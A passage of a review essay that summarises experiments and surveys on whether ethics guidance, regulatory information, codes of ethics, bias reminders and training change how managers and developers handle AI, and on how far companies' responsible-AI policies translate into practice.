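It did seem to matter when the managers had to choose between the software and the existing process. Mathematics made a critical report more persuasive by 0.21 SD. Cowgill and colleagues write that it made a favourable report more persuasive by 0.27 SD, but their regression table shows that 0.27 is the difference between the two effects. The effect on favourable reports is therefore

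−0.21 + 0.27 = 0.06 SD,

which is indistinguishable from zero. On these figures, mathematics helped AI's critics more than its promoters.

Even the effects on this forced choice may not be real, because they reverse by almost exactly the same amount once the managers imagine six months of engineering. Favourable reports then appear to make them less likely to choose the software, which is hard to believe. The reversal looks more like a quirk of the data than a change of mind, so the answers on the scale are a safer guide. For organisers of AI ethics courses, the choice of expert probably matters more than the number of equations on the slides.

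### A paragraph about the law

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) found that reading about AI regulation made managers rate several ethical issues as more important but reduced their plans to adopt AI. An earlier version by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives detailed results.

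One experiment involved 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at firms with at least 50 employees. One group read that firms need to think about bias, safety, privacy and how to explain an algorithm's decisions, with no mention of regulation. The others instead read about one of four kinds of law: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made firms report on their AI systems; the plans of their own industry's regulator; existing laws on negligence and discrimination; or California's new privacy law.

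The table compares each of these groups with the group that read nothing about regulation. The second column shows the change in the number of business processes in which managers would use AI the following year, which averaged 3.4. The ratings can be read roughly as standard deviations.

| Text about | Planned uses of AI | Safety | Privacy | Bias | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 (16%) | +0.24 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
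| Industry regulator | −0.39 (11%) | +0.30 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Existing laws | −0.62 (18%) | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| California privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

Safety is the only issue that managers rated as clearly more important after every text. They rated privacy as more important after the texts on existing laws and the privacy law, and transparency as more important after the text on the industry regulator. The evidence is weakest for bias, where no increase is significant at the 5% level. The fall in planned uses of AI is significant for every text except the one about the industry regulator.

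The comparison group had also just read about safety, privacy and bias, so the differences can't be due merely to managers seeing these subjects mentioned and guessing that the researchers expected them to care. The experiment therefore tested what legal information adds to a general reminder about ethics, but not whether the reminder itself had any effect.

The result for existing laws is the most relevant to the dispute over whether managers lack knowledge or incentives. These laws already applied to the managers' firms, so reading about them did not change what the firms could be sued for. Yet it reduced planned uses of AI at least as much as reading about a bill that Congress had not passed. Lee and colleagues infer that managers were not thinking about their existing liability. If so, a legal incentive works better when somebody reminds managers of it, and a course could do that.

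#### More strategy and less training

Lee and colleagues also asked how managers would divide their AI budgets. Out of every $100,000, managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act would spend about $3,000 more on AI strategy and $2,200 more on hiring people to run AI systems. They would spend about $2,300 less on training current staff to program and use AI. Only the increase for strategy is significant at the 5% level. The total budget did not detectably change.

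Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think", but the survey described strategy only as fitting the firm's AI plans to its overall business strategy. The extra $3,000 might therefore pay for a risk review or for a consultant's advice about growth. The $2,300 cut was to technical training, so it doesn't mean less teaching about ethics, but staff who understand a system less well will also find it harder to supervise. The AI literacy duty gives European firms a reason not to make that cut.

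Planned uses of AI fell mainly at firms with annual revenue below $10 million. Small firms may be more cautious because they cannot afford lawyers, rather than because their AI systems are more dangerous.

When asked who was primarily responsible for ethical problems with AI in their business, 39% of the managers chose managers, 21% chose the suppliers of AI products and 17% chose engineers. The legal information generally did not change these answers.

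### When rejecting an algorithm moves the harm

Using less AI reduces the harm from AI, but someone still has to do the work. Suppose a company shortlists 500 people for jobs every six months from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally well qualified. A fair process would choose about 250 women. The company's recruiters choose 200, so 50 women miss out because of their bias. The proposed software would choose 230, so 20 women would miss out. Six months of engineering would reduce that to 10.

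A manager reads that algorithmic bias is unavoidable, which is true of this software, and rejects the software. The table shows how many women would lose a place over two years (four rounds of hiring) under her decision and three others. The last column repeats the calculation for a company with much fairer recruiters, where only 10 women lose a place in each round because of the recruiters' bias.

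| Decision | Biased recruiters | Fairer recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the software | 4 × 50 = 200 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Adopt it as it is | 4 × 20 = 80 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Improve it for six months, then adopt it | 50 + 3 × 10 = 80 | 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 |
| Adopt it now and improve it within six months | 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 | 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 |

Rejecting the software does the most harm of the four options at the company with biased recruiters, and the least at the other company. To find out which kind of company she works for, the manager has to measure what her recruiters do, because a general essay about AI doesn't contain that information.

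An evaluation of her ethics course might easily miss this. If researchers count complaints about AI, rejecting the software looks like a success at both companies. A refused launch is good evidence that a manager has changed her behavior, but researchers also need to look at what the firm does instead.

Comparing software with people can also mislead. In both of Cowgill and colleagues' cases the software was less biased than the existing process, so a lesson that made managers keener on algorithms was bound to seem beneficial. The experiment cannot show whether the same lesson would make them adopt software that was worse than their staff. Researchers would need to include both kinds of case to find out. A lesson that raises approvals from 50% to 70% for good and bad systems alike has only made managers more enthusiastic, whereas one that raises approvals to 70% for good systems and lowers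 them to 30% for bad ones has improved their judgement.

Nor is an average always the right thing to compare. The insurance company's clerks presumably pay some fraudulent refunds already, and its AI agent might pay fewer in a normal month. But a clerk who falls for a trick usually pays one refund, whereas a thief who finds an email that fools the agent can send it 1,000 times. At $500 each, that is

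1,000 × $500 = $500,000.

The clerks' record is a useful standard for ordinary mistakes, but it can't replace a test with hostile emails and a limit on total payments.

### Survey answers and real decisions

Neither experiment measured what managers later did at work. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers who ran the regulation survey, acknowledges that the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. Cowgill and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple reminders about bias led engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer, but the managers in their own experiment only answered questions.

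Participants who played executives in the hiring and lending cases could reject software without annoying a supplier, losing a bonus or having to persuade a boss. Managers making real decisions might therefore respond less to an essay than the participants did. They might also respond more to the threat of a lawsuit, since nobody could sue participants over their survey answers.

The managers answered almost immediately after reading. In the regulation survey, they took an average of 7.3 minutes to complete the whole survey, including reading the text. A course would give them more time to absorb an argument and hear objections to it, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasted.

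The technology has also changed. The systems in the lending and hiring cases scored applications, and a person could ignore the score, whereas an AI agent can act before anyone checks its work. Using no AI at all is also less realistic than it was in 2019, so a lesson for today's managers has to help them decide what an agent may do and who checks it.

### Managers in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have also mostly used short messages and collected answers immediately afterward. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. About three quarters said their teams used AI at least weekly, and more than 70% felt positive about it. Each manager watched one of three videos, about two minutes long, on how AI can raise productivity, how it can replace workers, or, for comparison,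 which companies make it.

The video about replacing workers reduced managers' plans to adopt AI, and their willingness to argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it were less keen on AI than the average manager in the comparison group. The video about productivity had no effect on average, perhaps because most managers had already heard that AI can raise productivity.

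Managers who learned that AI threatens jobs lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 SD and became no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the information made managers more cautious in general. As with the rejected hiring software, using less AI did not reduce the harm that the lesson was about. A course on AI and employment should perhaps spend less time on forecasts and more on what managers can do for their staff, such as retraining them before their tasks disappear.

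*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) reports on a survey of Danish firms. Information about AI's economic effects and regulation made managers somewhat more likely to express concern, but it did not significantly change which policies they supported.

Practical instruction has had some success on tests. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) compared people who had taken a short lesson on AI risks with an untaught group. One question, about office ethics, described an AI tool that had identified eight employees as likely to click on fraudulent emails, and a personnel department that wanted to publish their names. Among the taught group, 52% gave the best answer, compared with 36% of the untaught group. The lesson also helped people deal with a supposed request from the chief executive for gift cards (80% against 65%), but it made little difference with an urgent form from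 the finance department (85.5% against 84%), because most people already knew what to do about the form.

The experiment that comes closest to testing managers' conduct is about how firms describe AI agents. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 personnel and finance managers documents with deliberate errors to check and approve. They attributed identical documents to an "AI tool" for some managers, an "AI employee" for others, and a human colleague for the rest.

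Labelling the author an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no detectable difference on average. But it did make a difference among the 23% of managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. They caught about 37% of the errors when the author was an "AI employee", compared with about 44% when it was an "AI tool". Under the "AI employee" label, they also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI system, and asked for further review more often.

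Wiles and colleagues did not choose which firms put AI agents on their charts, so something else about those firms could explain why their managers responded. The result also comes from a subgroup, after no effect appeared in the whole sample. Still, the managers had to find errors, which is closer to supervising AI than saying how much they care about safety.

If the finding holds up, a firm that calls its AI agents colleagues could undo some of what it teaches managers about checking them. For example, the insurance manager might learn in training that she is responsible for the refund agent, then return to work and find it listed as a colleague with a name, a job title and a performance review.

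## Experiments on ethical guidance for software and AI developers

The managers in the previous experiments judged AI systems that others had built. Researchers have also tested ethical guidance on people who build software, using material that ranged from a professional code of ethics to a technical paper on correcting bias. In two of these experiments, participants had to write working code, which is closer to what people do at work than a manager's survey answers are.

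### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they were a company's new lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

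Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma was modelled on the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut pollution to legal levels only when it detected an official test.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The table shows how many chose the worse option in two of the dilemmas.

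| Choice | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take data home on a personal hard drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

Two fifths of the professionals would have built the cheating software, about twice the share among students. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

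The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the code changed the answers of roughly one person in four. It would probably have missed a smaller but still worthwhile effect, such as a drop in the share willing to cheat from 38% to 25%. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics.

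*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the experiment, alongside other research, as support for the broader idea that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

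The students' answers did differ by whether they mentioned Dieselgate when asked afterwards if they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned it would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they see the connection between their own choices and a notorious case. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news may differ from the rest, and those who recognised the scandal also knew which answer looked bad.

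### Better data, a reminder or a technical paper

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined the algorithms that about 400 machine-learning engineers built. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application. The engineers trained their algorithms on records of adults who had taken a standard international test, then made predictions for 20,000 other people whose real scores the researchers knew.

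About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers. Bootcamp participants averaged 1.2 years of work experience and freelancers 3.9, so the results mainly describe people at the start of their careers.

The researchers randomly gave the engineers one of four combinations of data and guidance.

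| Training data | Guidance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | The largest reduction in bias |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not less biased ones |
| Biased | The reminder and a short technical paper | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

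In *Biased Programmers?*, their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the biased data a "dataset of convenience". It over-represented people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which put women at a disadvantage. A company can create the same problem by training a hiring algorithm on its current staff, because the good applicants it turned away are missing from the records. The 20,000 people in the final test were representative, so engineers with biased data had a reason to correct for it.

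#### Why a more accurate algorithm can be just as biased

Predictions can be wrong because of bias, which is their average error in one direction, or variance, which is how widely they scatter around their own average. In an invented example, a woman's true maths score is 100, and three engineers' algorithms each predict it.

| | Three predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
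|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70, 90, 110 | 90 | −10 | 267 | 367 |
| With less variance | 85, 90, 95 | 90 | −10 | 17 | 117 |
| With less bias | 80, 100, 120 | 100 | 0 | 267 | 267 |

The last column is the square of the bias plus the variance. In the second row, for example,

(−10)² + 17 = 117.

The reminder mainly had the effect shown in the second row. Predictions became more accurate because they scattered less, but reducing scatter does not correct a tendency to underrate women. A firm that judged the algorithms only by total error would prefer the one in the second row to the one in the third, even though it still underrates the woman by 10 points on average.

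If a woman applies for many jobs, scattered errors will help her at some companies and hurt her at others, but a bias that all the algorithms share will count against her at every one. A manager who wants to know whether a reminder has made a system fairer therefore needs the average error for women and men separately. Cowgill and colleagues also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their gender, a check that a firm could easily copy.

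#### The paper that most engineers did not use

The technical paper explained in plain language how to correct for a sample that leaves some people out. Such methods typically give more weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias. Most engineers did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

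This does not necessarily mean that the paper harmed them. The engineers who understood it may have been the most capable, and would have built better algorithms anyway. Excluding those engineers leaves the less capable ones, who would do worse than a mixed group even if the paper had no effect on them. Comparing everyone who received the paper with everyone who received only the reminder would avoid this problem. The four-page report on the experiment gives the direction of the results but few of their sizes.

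Before the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua predicted that programmers might misunderstand the technical advice, ignore it or apply it incorrectly. A course could address misunderstanding and incorrect application by having engineers practise the method on a small dataset and checking their work. An engineering degree has time for that, but a firm that emails its developers a paper on the day they start a project probably gets a result similar to the experiment's.

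#### Effort, pay and the choice of staff

A third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' own behaviour. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives. The researchers had randomly varied the accuracy students needed to pass the assignment and the extra credit for doing better. Cowgill and colleagues explain that engineers are more willing to work another hour when the data are good because that hour achieves more. A manager's bonus for accuracy may therefore achieve little if she has not first paid for better data.

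The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities or people with low scores on a psychological test of gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. However, two men's algorithms tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of the errors than averaging two men's.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of reminders, because the engineers had to use the data they received. At a company, an engineer who learns that the data may be biased can ask for better data, which was the most effective remedy in the experiment. Someone with a budget decides whether she gets it, so the reminder might do more good if it also reached the manager.

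### Telling developers to follow privacy law

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, tested a plain instruction to obey the law. They recruited 30 professional developers in Germany to work on a prototype health app for up to five hours. Three of the tasks raised questions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: deleting a patient's account, letting doctors search for past treatments and sending advertisements to users.

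A developer could get every function working and still break the law. For example, deleting a patient's records from the live database left copies in the backups, and a simple search would show any doctor every patient's medical history. The researchers randomly divided the developers into three groups of ten and checked their code.

| What developers received | Fully compliant solutions | Partly compliant solutions | Average time |
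|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 3 hours 1 minute |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 3 of 29 | 3 of 29 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The instruction and a privacy expert on chat | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3 hours 47 minutes |

The results improve down the table, but each group had ten people, so one or two good developers could account for much of the difference. A safer conclusion is that neither form of help came close to solving the problem, since developers got fewer than a quarter of the solutions fully right even with an expert available.

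Only four of the ten developers who could consult the expert did so. Developers often worried about being a burden, even though answering them was the expert's job. They were also not very confident in their own solutions, so overconfidence does not explain why they did not ask. A manager could reduce the awkwardness by scheduling a conversation with the expert as part of the project, so that developers do not have to request one.

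In interviews afterwards, ten developers said that the patient's data also had to be deleted from the backups, but only two had deleted it there. Some may have thought of it only when the interviewer asked. Others presumably knew but put it off, since participants tended to concentrate on getting the app to work and keeping it secure. An instruction to "delete this patient's records from the backups too" would probably have worked better than a general one to protect privacy, although the experiment did not test this.

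Some organisations go further and turn the law into rules that software can process. Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsible automatically processable regulation* that such systems began as academic projects, are now used by states and companies, and create problems for citizens that still need solutions. Encoding a rule once could spare thousands of developers from interpreting it. But somebody still has to interpret the rule to encode it, for example by deciding whether "delete" includes backups, and a mistake would affect every program that relies on the encoded rule.

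### Stories about the developer's own system

The result for students who recognised Dieselgate suggests that a vivid case may influence people more than a code. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). They used a language model to generate surprising and severe harms that a developer's own project might cause. They avoided famous scandals because developers have heard so many of them and see little connection to their own work.

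In one of their examples, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift then breaks down with the building's only disabled employee inside. A developer who works on maintenance schedules may never have thought of them as a question of fairness.

Each of the 29 participants reviewed one of their own AI projects twice, looking for a different kind of unfairness each time. They did the first review without any stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either two of these vivid stories or two ordinary ones of similar length, also written by a language model.

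| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first review (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent on the second review | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first review | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second review | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second review | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read the vivid stories spent twice as long on the second review as those who read ordinary ones, and they listed one more harm on average. The stories were about equally long, so reading time does not explain the difference. To recruit people with little interest in responsible AI, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general. This makes the result more relevant to an ordinary development team than a result from volunteers for an ethics workshop would be.

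Still, a longer list of problems does not necessarily make a system safer. A researcher sat with the participants and asked them to think aloud, so they were less able to rush than they would be at work. Some of the invented stories were also too melodramatic to seem relevant, and a team that reads one before every project may soon tire of them, as with the real headlines. The stories seem most useful at the start of a project, when a manager can still set aside time to fix what the team finds.

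### Instructions that a coding agent reads

A manager who buys an AI system can influence the conditions its developers work under, though she usually cannot change how they think. The insurance manager could give the refund agent's developers a sample of real customer emails, including badly written ones and some from customers who struggle with English. She could tie part of the supplier's payment to the agent's results on that sample, reported separately for each group of customers. She could also schedule a week for repairs, since developers can do little about a test result they receive the day before launch.

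Her written instructions may now also go to AI coding agents, which write and change software themselves. Developers increasingly use these agents and set rules for them in configuration files. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 702 passages about ethical matters from 679 such files. They found 30 kinds of concrete rules, but these mainly concerned developers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society.

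According to Gao and Banyongrakkul, nobody has yet tested whether the agents in these projects follow the rules. This would be much easier to test than a code of ethics for people, because a firm can give an agent the same task hundreds of times. The insurance company could repeatedly ask a coding agent to write the function that deletes a customer's account, with a line about backups in the configuration file half the time, and count how often the function actually deletes the customer's records.

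## What companies do after adopting responsible-AI policies

Once a company has adopted a responsible-AI policy, its staff have to find time to apply it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build, design or manage AI products at companies. More than 120 of the studies report that even staff with responsible-AI duties often know too little to do the work well. More than 120 also report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching AI.

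Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine know the field well, but they were partly reviewing their own work, because they have all published studies that qualified for the review.

### More awareness and more formal checks

In interviews between 2019 and 2022, developers often said they had never considered fairness or transparency relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Developers who discovered that a model was biased had sometimes done so by chance.

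Studies since 2023 describe more organised efforts. Companies have appointed AI ethics specialists, set up committees to review products and adapted free software that tests whether a model treats groups of people differently. At some companies, keeping good records of how a model performs now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies, and researchers who look for responsible-AI specialists to interview will end up at companies that employ them. In one reviewed study, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought that people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and made the dangers of AI a common topic of conversation, so company policies or courses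 may not be the cause.

Deng and colleagues also distinguish awareness from knowledge. The insurance manager may be aware that her company has a policy on AI agents without knowing how to test an agent.

### Missing skills and short deadlines

Practitioners' mistakes are better evidence of missing knowledge than their complaints are. In one study, people tried to make a model fairer by deleting the data on sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a career break. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding what the tests measured, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

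Generative AI has widened these gaps. A tester can count how often a loan model approves or rejects customers in each group, but a chatbot can give millions of different answers, and practitioners struggle to define what a fair one would be.

Practitioners' complaints about company priorities concern time, staff and money. Lancaster and colleagues interviewed practitioners who said that they had become more aware of responsible AI over the years, but that unreasonable deadlines held them back. Smith and colleagues found the same problem among specialists in AI fairness. Many had developed their own testing procedures and ways around obstacles inside their companies, but short deadlines, which more training in testing would not have extended, often limited them to superficial tests.

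Formal committees don't necessarily solve this. Hadley and colleagues studied algorithm review boards, which examine AI systems roughly as hospital ethics boards examine medical research. Deng and colleagues report that these boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, money or a fixed place in product development. In the American diversity programmes, naming someone responsible worked better than training, but a board without authority may achieve much less.

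Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but change little. They cite Lauren Edelman's research, which found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts could treat these as evidence of good faith even when employers' practices stayed the same.

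### Two controlled experiments in 161 studies

Many of the reviewed papers recommend more training, at university or at work. Most of this advice comes from asking practitioners what they lack. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 papers, and only two used controlled experiments.

An engineer who tells an interviewer that she needs training probably does find the work difficult, but neither of them can know what she would have done differently with it. Studying people who have already had support doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations helped them learn to use the software. But a company that pays for lessons probably also allows time for the tests, and interviews cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the time.

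The lack of experiments doesn't show that training fails. The review left out studies whose only participants were students or members of the public, so it doesn't cover everything known about teaching AI ethics. But this literature mostly reports the opinions of people who want training, so it doesn't prove that training changes companies.

### Written policies and working controls

Surveys of compliance staff give a rough idea of how many companies go beyond writing a policy. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, surveyed ethics and compliance leaders at 134 organisations in June 2026. Its head of marketing, Petre (2026), in *An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer*, reports that nearly 75% had a written policy on using AI, while 28% monitored or audited how staff used it. Even if every organisation with monitoring also had a policy, that leaves

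75% − 28% = 47%

with a policy and no monitoring. Only 13% required staff to document AI-assisted work, and 10% of the leaders felt very prepared for questions about AI from a regulator, an auditor or their own board.

Ethisphere's partner in the survey, Ethena, sells compliance training, and both companies benefit if readers decide that a policy isn't enough. However, 95% of the respondents worked in ethics and compliance (Ethisphere, 2026). They were often describing controls they had helped to design, so they would be more tempted to exaggerate those controls than to understate them.

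Petre also reports that, among companies with unusually developed ethics programmes, 42% had separately audited their responsible use of AI over two years, while 79% had audited their rules on gifts and entertainment. Most (86%) reserved the right to audit their suppliers, but only 24% had an AI provision in their supplier code. The insurance company could likewise have the right to inspect its refund agent's supplier but no standard to inspect it against.

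Other surveys give lower figures for policies, partly because their respondents differ. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training and certificates, polled more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. It found that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and 25% had no active policy. The remaining 37% presumably had something less formal or did not know, so the poll may not contradict Ethisphere's 75% as much as it seems to.

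Employees may not know about a policy even where one exists, and a policy they have never heard of can hardly affect what they do. The Institute of Business Ethics' *An Ethical Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of over 12,000 working adults in 16 countries, in which only 30% were aware of AI ethics guidelines at their organisation. Some of the others surely worked for employers that had no guidelines, so lack of awareness doesn't explain the whole gap between 75% and 30%.

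The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and Acteon, a company that designs workplace training, interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026), a recurring theme was that organisations put little emphasis on teaching staff to think critically about AI output. Some leaders described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly, and some recognised that they had no clear way to check how individual employees used it.

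That last admission is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of training. A company that can't see how its staff use AI can't tell whether a course or its own policy changed anything.

Reports of harm from AI are a poor substitute for this information. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) observe in *Sceptical by design* that reported harms have kept rising while policies have spread. But companies also use far more AI than before. If a firm had two incidents with 10 systems and now has four with 40, its incident rate has halved from 20 to 10 per 100 systems, even though the number of incidents has doubled.

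### What companies tell the public

The largest set of figures comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies worldwide and draws on the companies' own publications.

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any training or reskilling for work with AI | 31% |
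| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Structured training across the organisation | 12% |
| Figures on who took the training or what it achieved | 8.1% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |
| Training aimed mainly at leaders | 1% |

The training in this table is meant to help employees adapt to working with AI, so some of it may not cover ethics. The share of companies that teach responsible AI to their staff and publish results is therefore probably below 8.1%.

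Some of the steep decline from strategy to practice in the table may reflect what companies choose to publish. The Thomson Reuters Foundation had a language model read annual reports, policies and web pages, and record a practice only where the documents clearly described it. Analysts checked at least 10% of the results, and companies could correct or add to their own entries. The foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction".

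Companies routinely describe their boards in annual reports, but they have less reason to publish an internal rule about who checks an AI system. Suppose that 40% of companies actually had such a rule, the same share that report board oversight, and that 31% of those companies mentioned it in public. The foundation would then find

0.31 × 40% = 12.4%,

exactly the share it did find. A model register is even less likely to appear in public, because it is a working document that might help competitors or hackers.

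Some companies also publish more than others. Among the 836 that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a human-oversight policy. The other figures in the table imply a share of about 6% among the remaining companies. Careful companies may well do both, but the same pattern would appear if companies differed only in how much they disclose.

Disclosures can also overstate what companies do. A company that announces human oversight may have given one employee 3,000 decisions a day to approve. The share of companies where a person effectively supervises AI could therefore be higher or lower than 12.4%.

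The organisations behind these figures also have their own interests. Thomson Reuters Institute's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* identifies the foundation as the corporate foundation of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and compliance products. The foundation offers companies its survey for free and wants them to disclose more, and UNESCO promotes the ethics recommendation on which the survey is based. These interests make the organisations more likely to present a company's non-disclosure as a failure, though they don't make the counts wrong.

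### Executives who mention responsible AI

What executives learn could affect what their companies do by changing what they pay attention to. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured attention to responsible AI using earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. They searched 2,452 transcripts from large American companies between 2011 and 2021 for words about responsible AI, and counted a company as paying attention in a given year if its executives mentioned the subject at least once. They then counted the successful patent applications each company filed the following year.

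Companies that paid attention filed many more patents. The estimate of 0.671 is on a logarithmic scale, so it means that they filed about

e^0.671 ≈ 1.96

times as many as comparable companies, or 96% more. After two different corrections for selection, the estimates fell to 0.167 and 0.143, equivalent to 18% and 15% more.

Xiong and colleagues say that these corrections support a causal interpretation, but the size of the drop is a reason for doubt. It suggests that much of the original difference came from the kind of company that mentions responsible AI. Their main analysis compares different companies in the same industry, rather than relying only on changes within each company. They adjusted for research spending and general talk about AI, but two companies with the same research budget can have very different laboratories. The one with the better AI laboratory will probably file more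 patents and face more questions from investors about AI.

They also conclude that steady attention works better than bursts, but this seems to conflict with their own measure. They measured steadiness by the standard deviation of a company's mentions over several years, and found that companies with a higher standard deviation, meaning their attention varied more, filed more patents.

Even a proven effect on patents would not show that these companies handled AI risk better, because a patented invention may be dangerous and a company gets no patent for cancelling a product. Xiong and colleagues found weak evidence that companies whose executives mentioned fairness filed about 37% fewer patents. They suggest that audits may take engineers away from inventing, and they mention Microsoft's decision in 2022 to restrict access to its emotion-recognition tools. If the tools were unfair, restricting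 them was good risk handling, regardless of its effect on patents.

The study's measure of "innovation risk" tracks how much a company's research spending varies relative to its sales, so it doesn't measure AI risk either. To study AI risk, researchers could compare what executives say on earnings calls with records of tests, delayed launches and incidents, but companies rarely publish those records.

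### Untrained or overruled

The two common complaints in Deng and colleagues' review correspond to the two views of what holds managers back, missing knowledge and missing authority. Counting papers cannot decide between them, because many papers contain both. If at least 121 of the 161 papers contain each complaint, then at least

121 + 121 − 161 = 81

contain both, or half the total. The counts also don't measure how serious either problem is. A study in which one engineer mentions deadlines and a study in which everyone does could count equally.

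The evidence from 2019 to 2025 slightly favours the view that staff lack authority. Awareness rose and companies appointed specialists, yet practitioners still complained in 2025, as they had in 2019, that responsible-AI work was a low priority. If companies had neglected the work mainly because they didn't know about it, this complaint should have become less common. Practitioners have complained about a lack of knowledge for just as long, but an obvious explanation is that staff have had to learn about new kinds of AI.

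How practitioners win support also suggests that incentives matter. They get more time and money by pointing to regulations, customers' demands or the long-term cost of a scandal. Like the paragraph about existing laws in the earlier survey experiment, these arguments give executives information, but they work by showing them what the company could lose. A general course on ethical principles might not do that.

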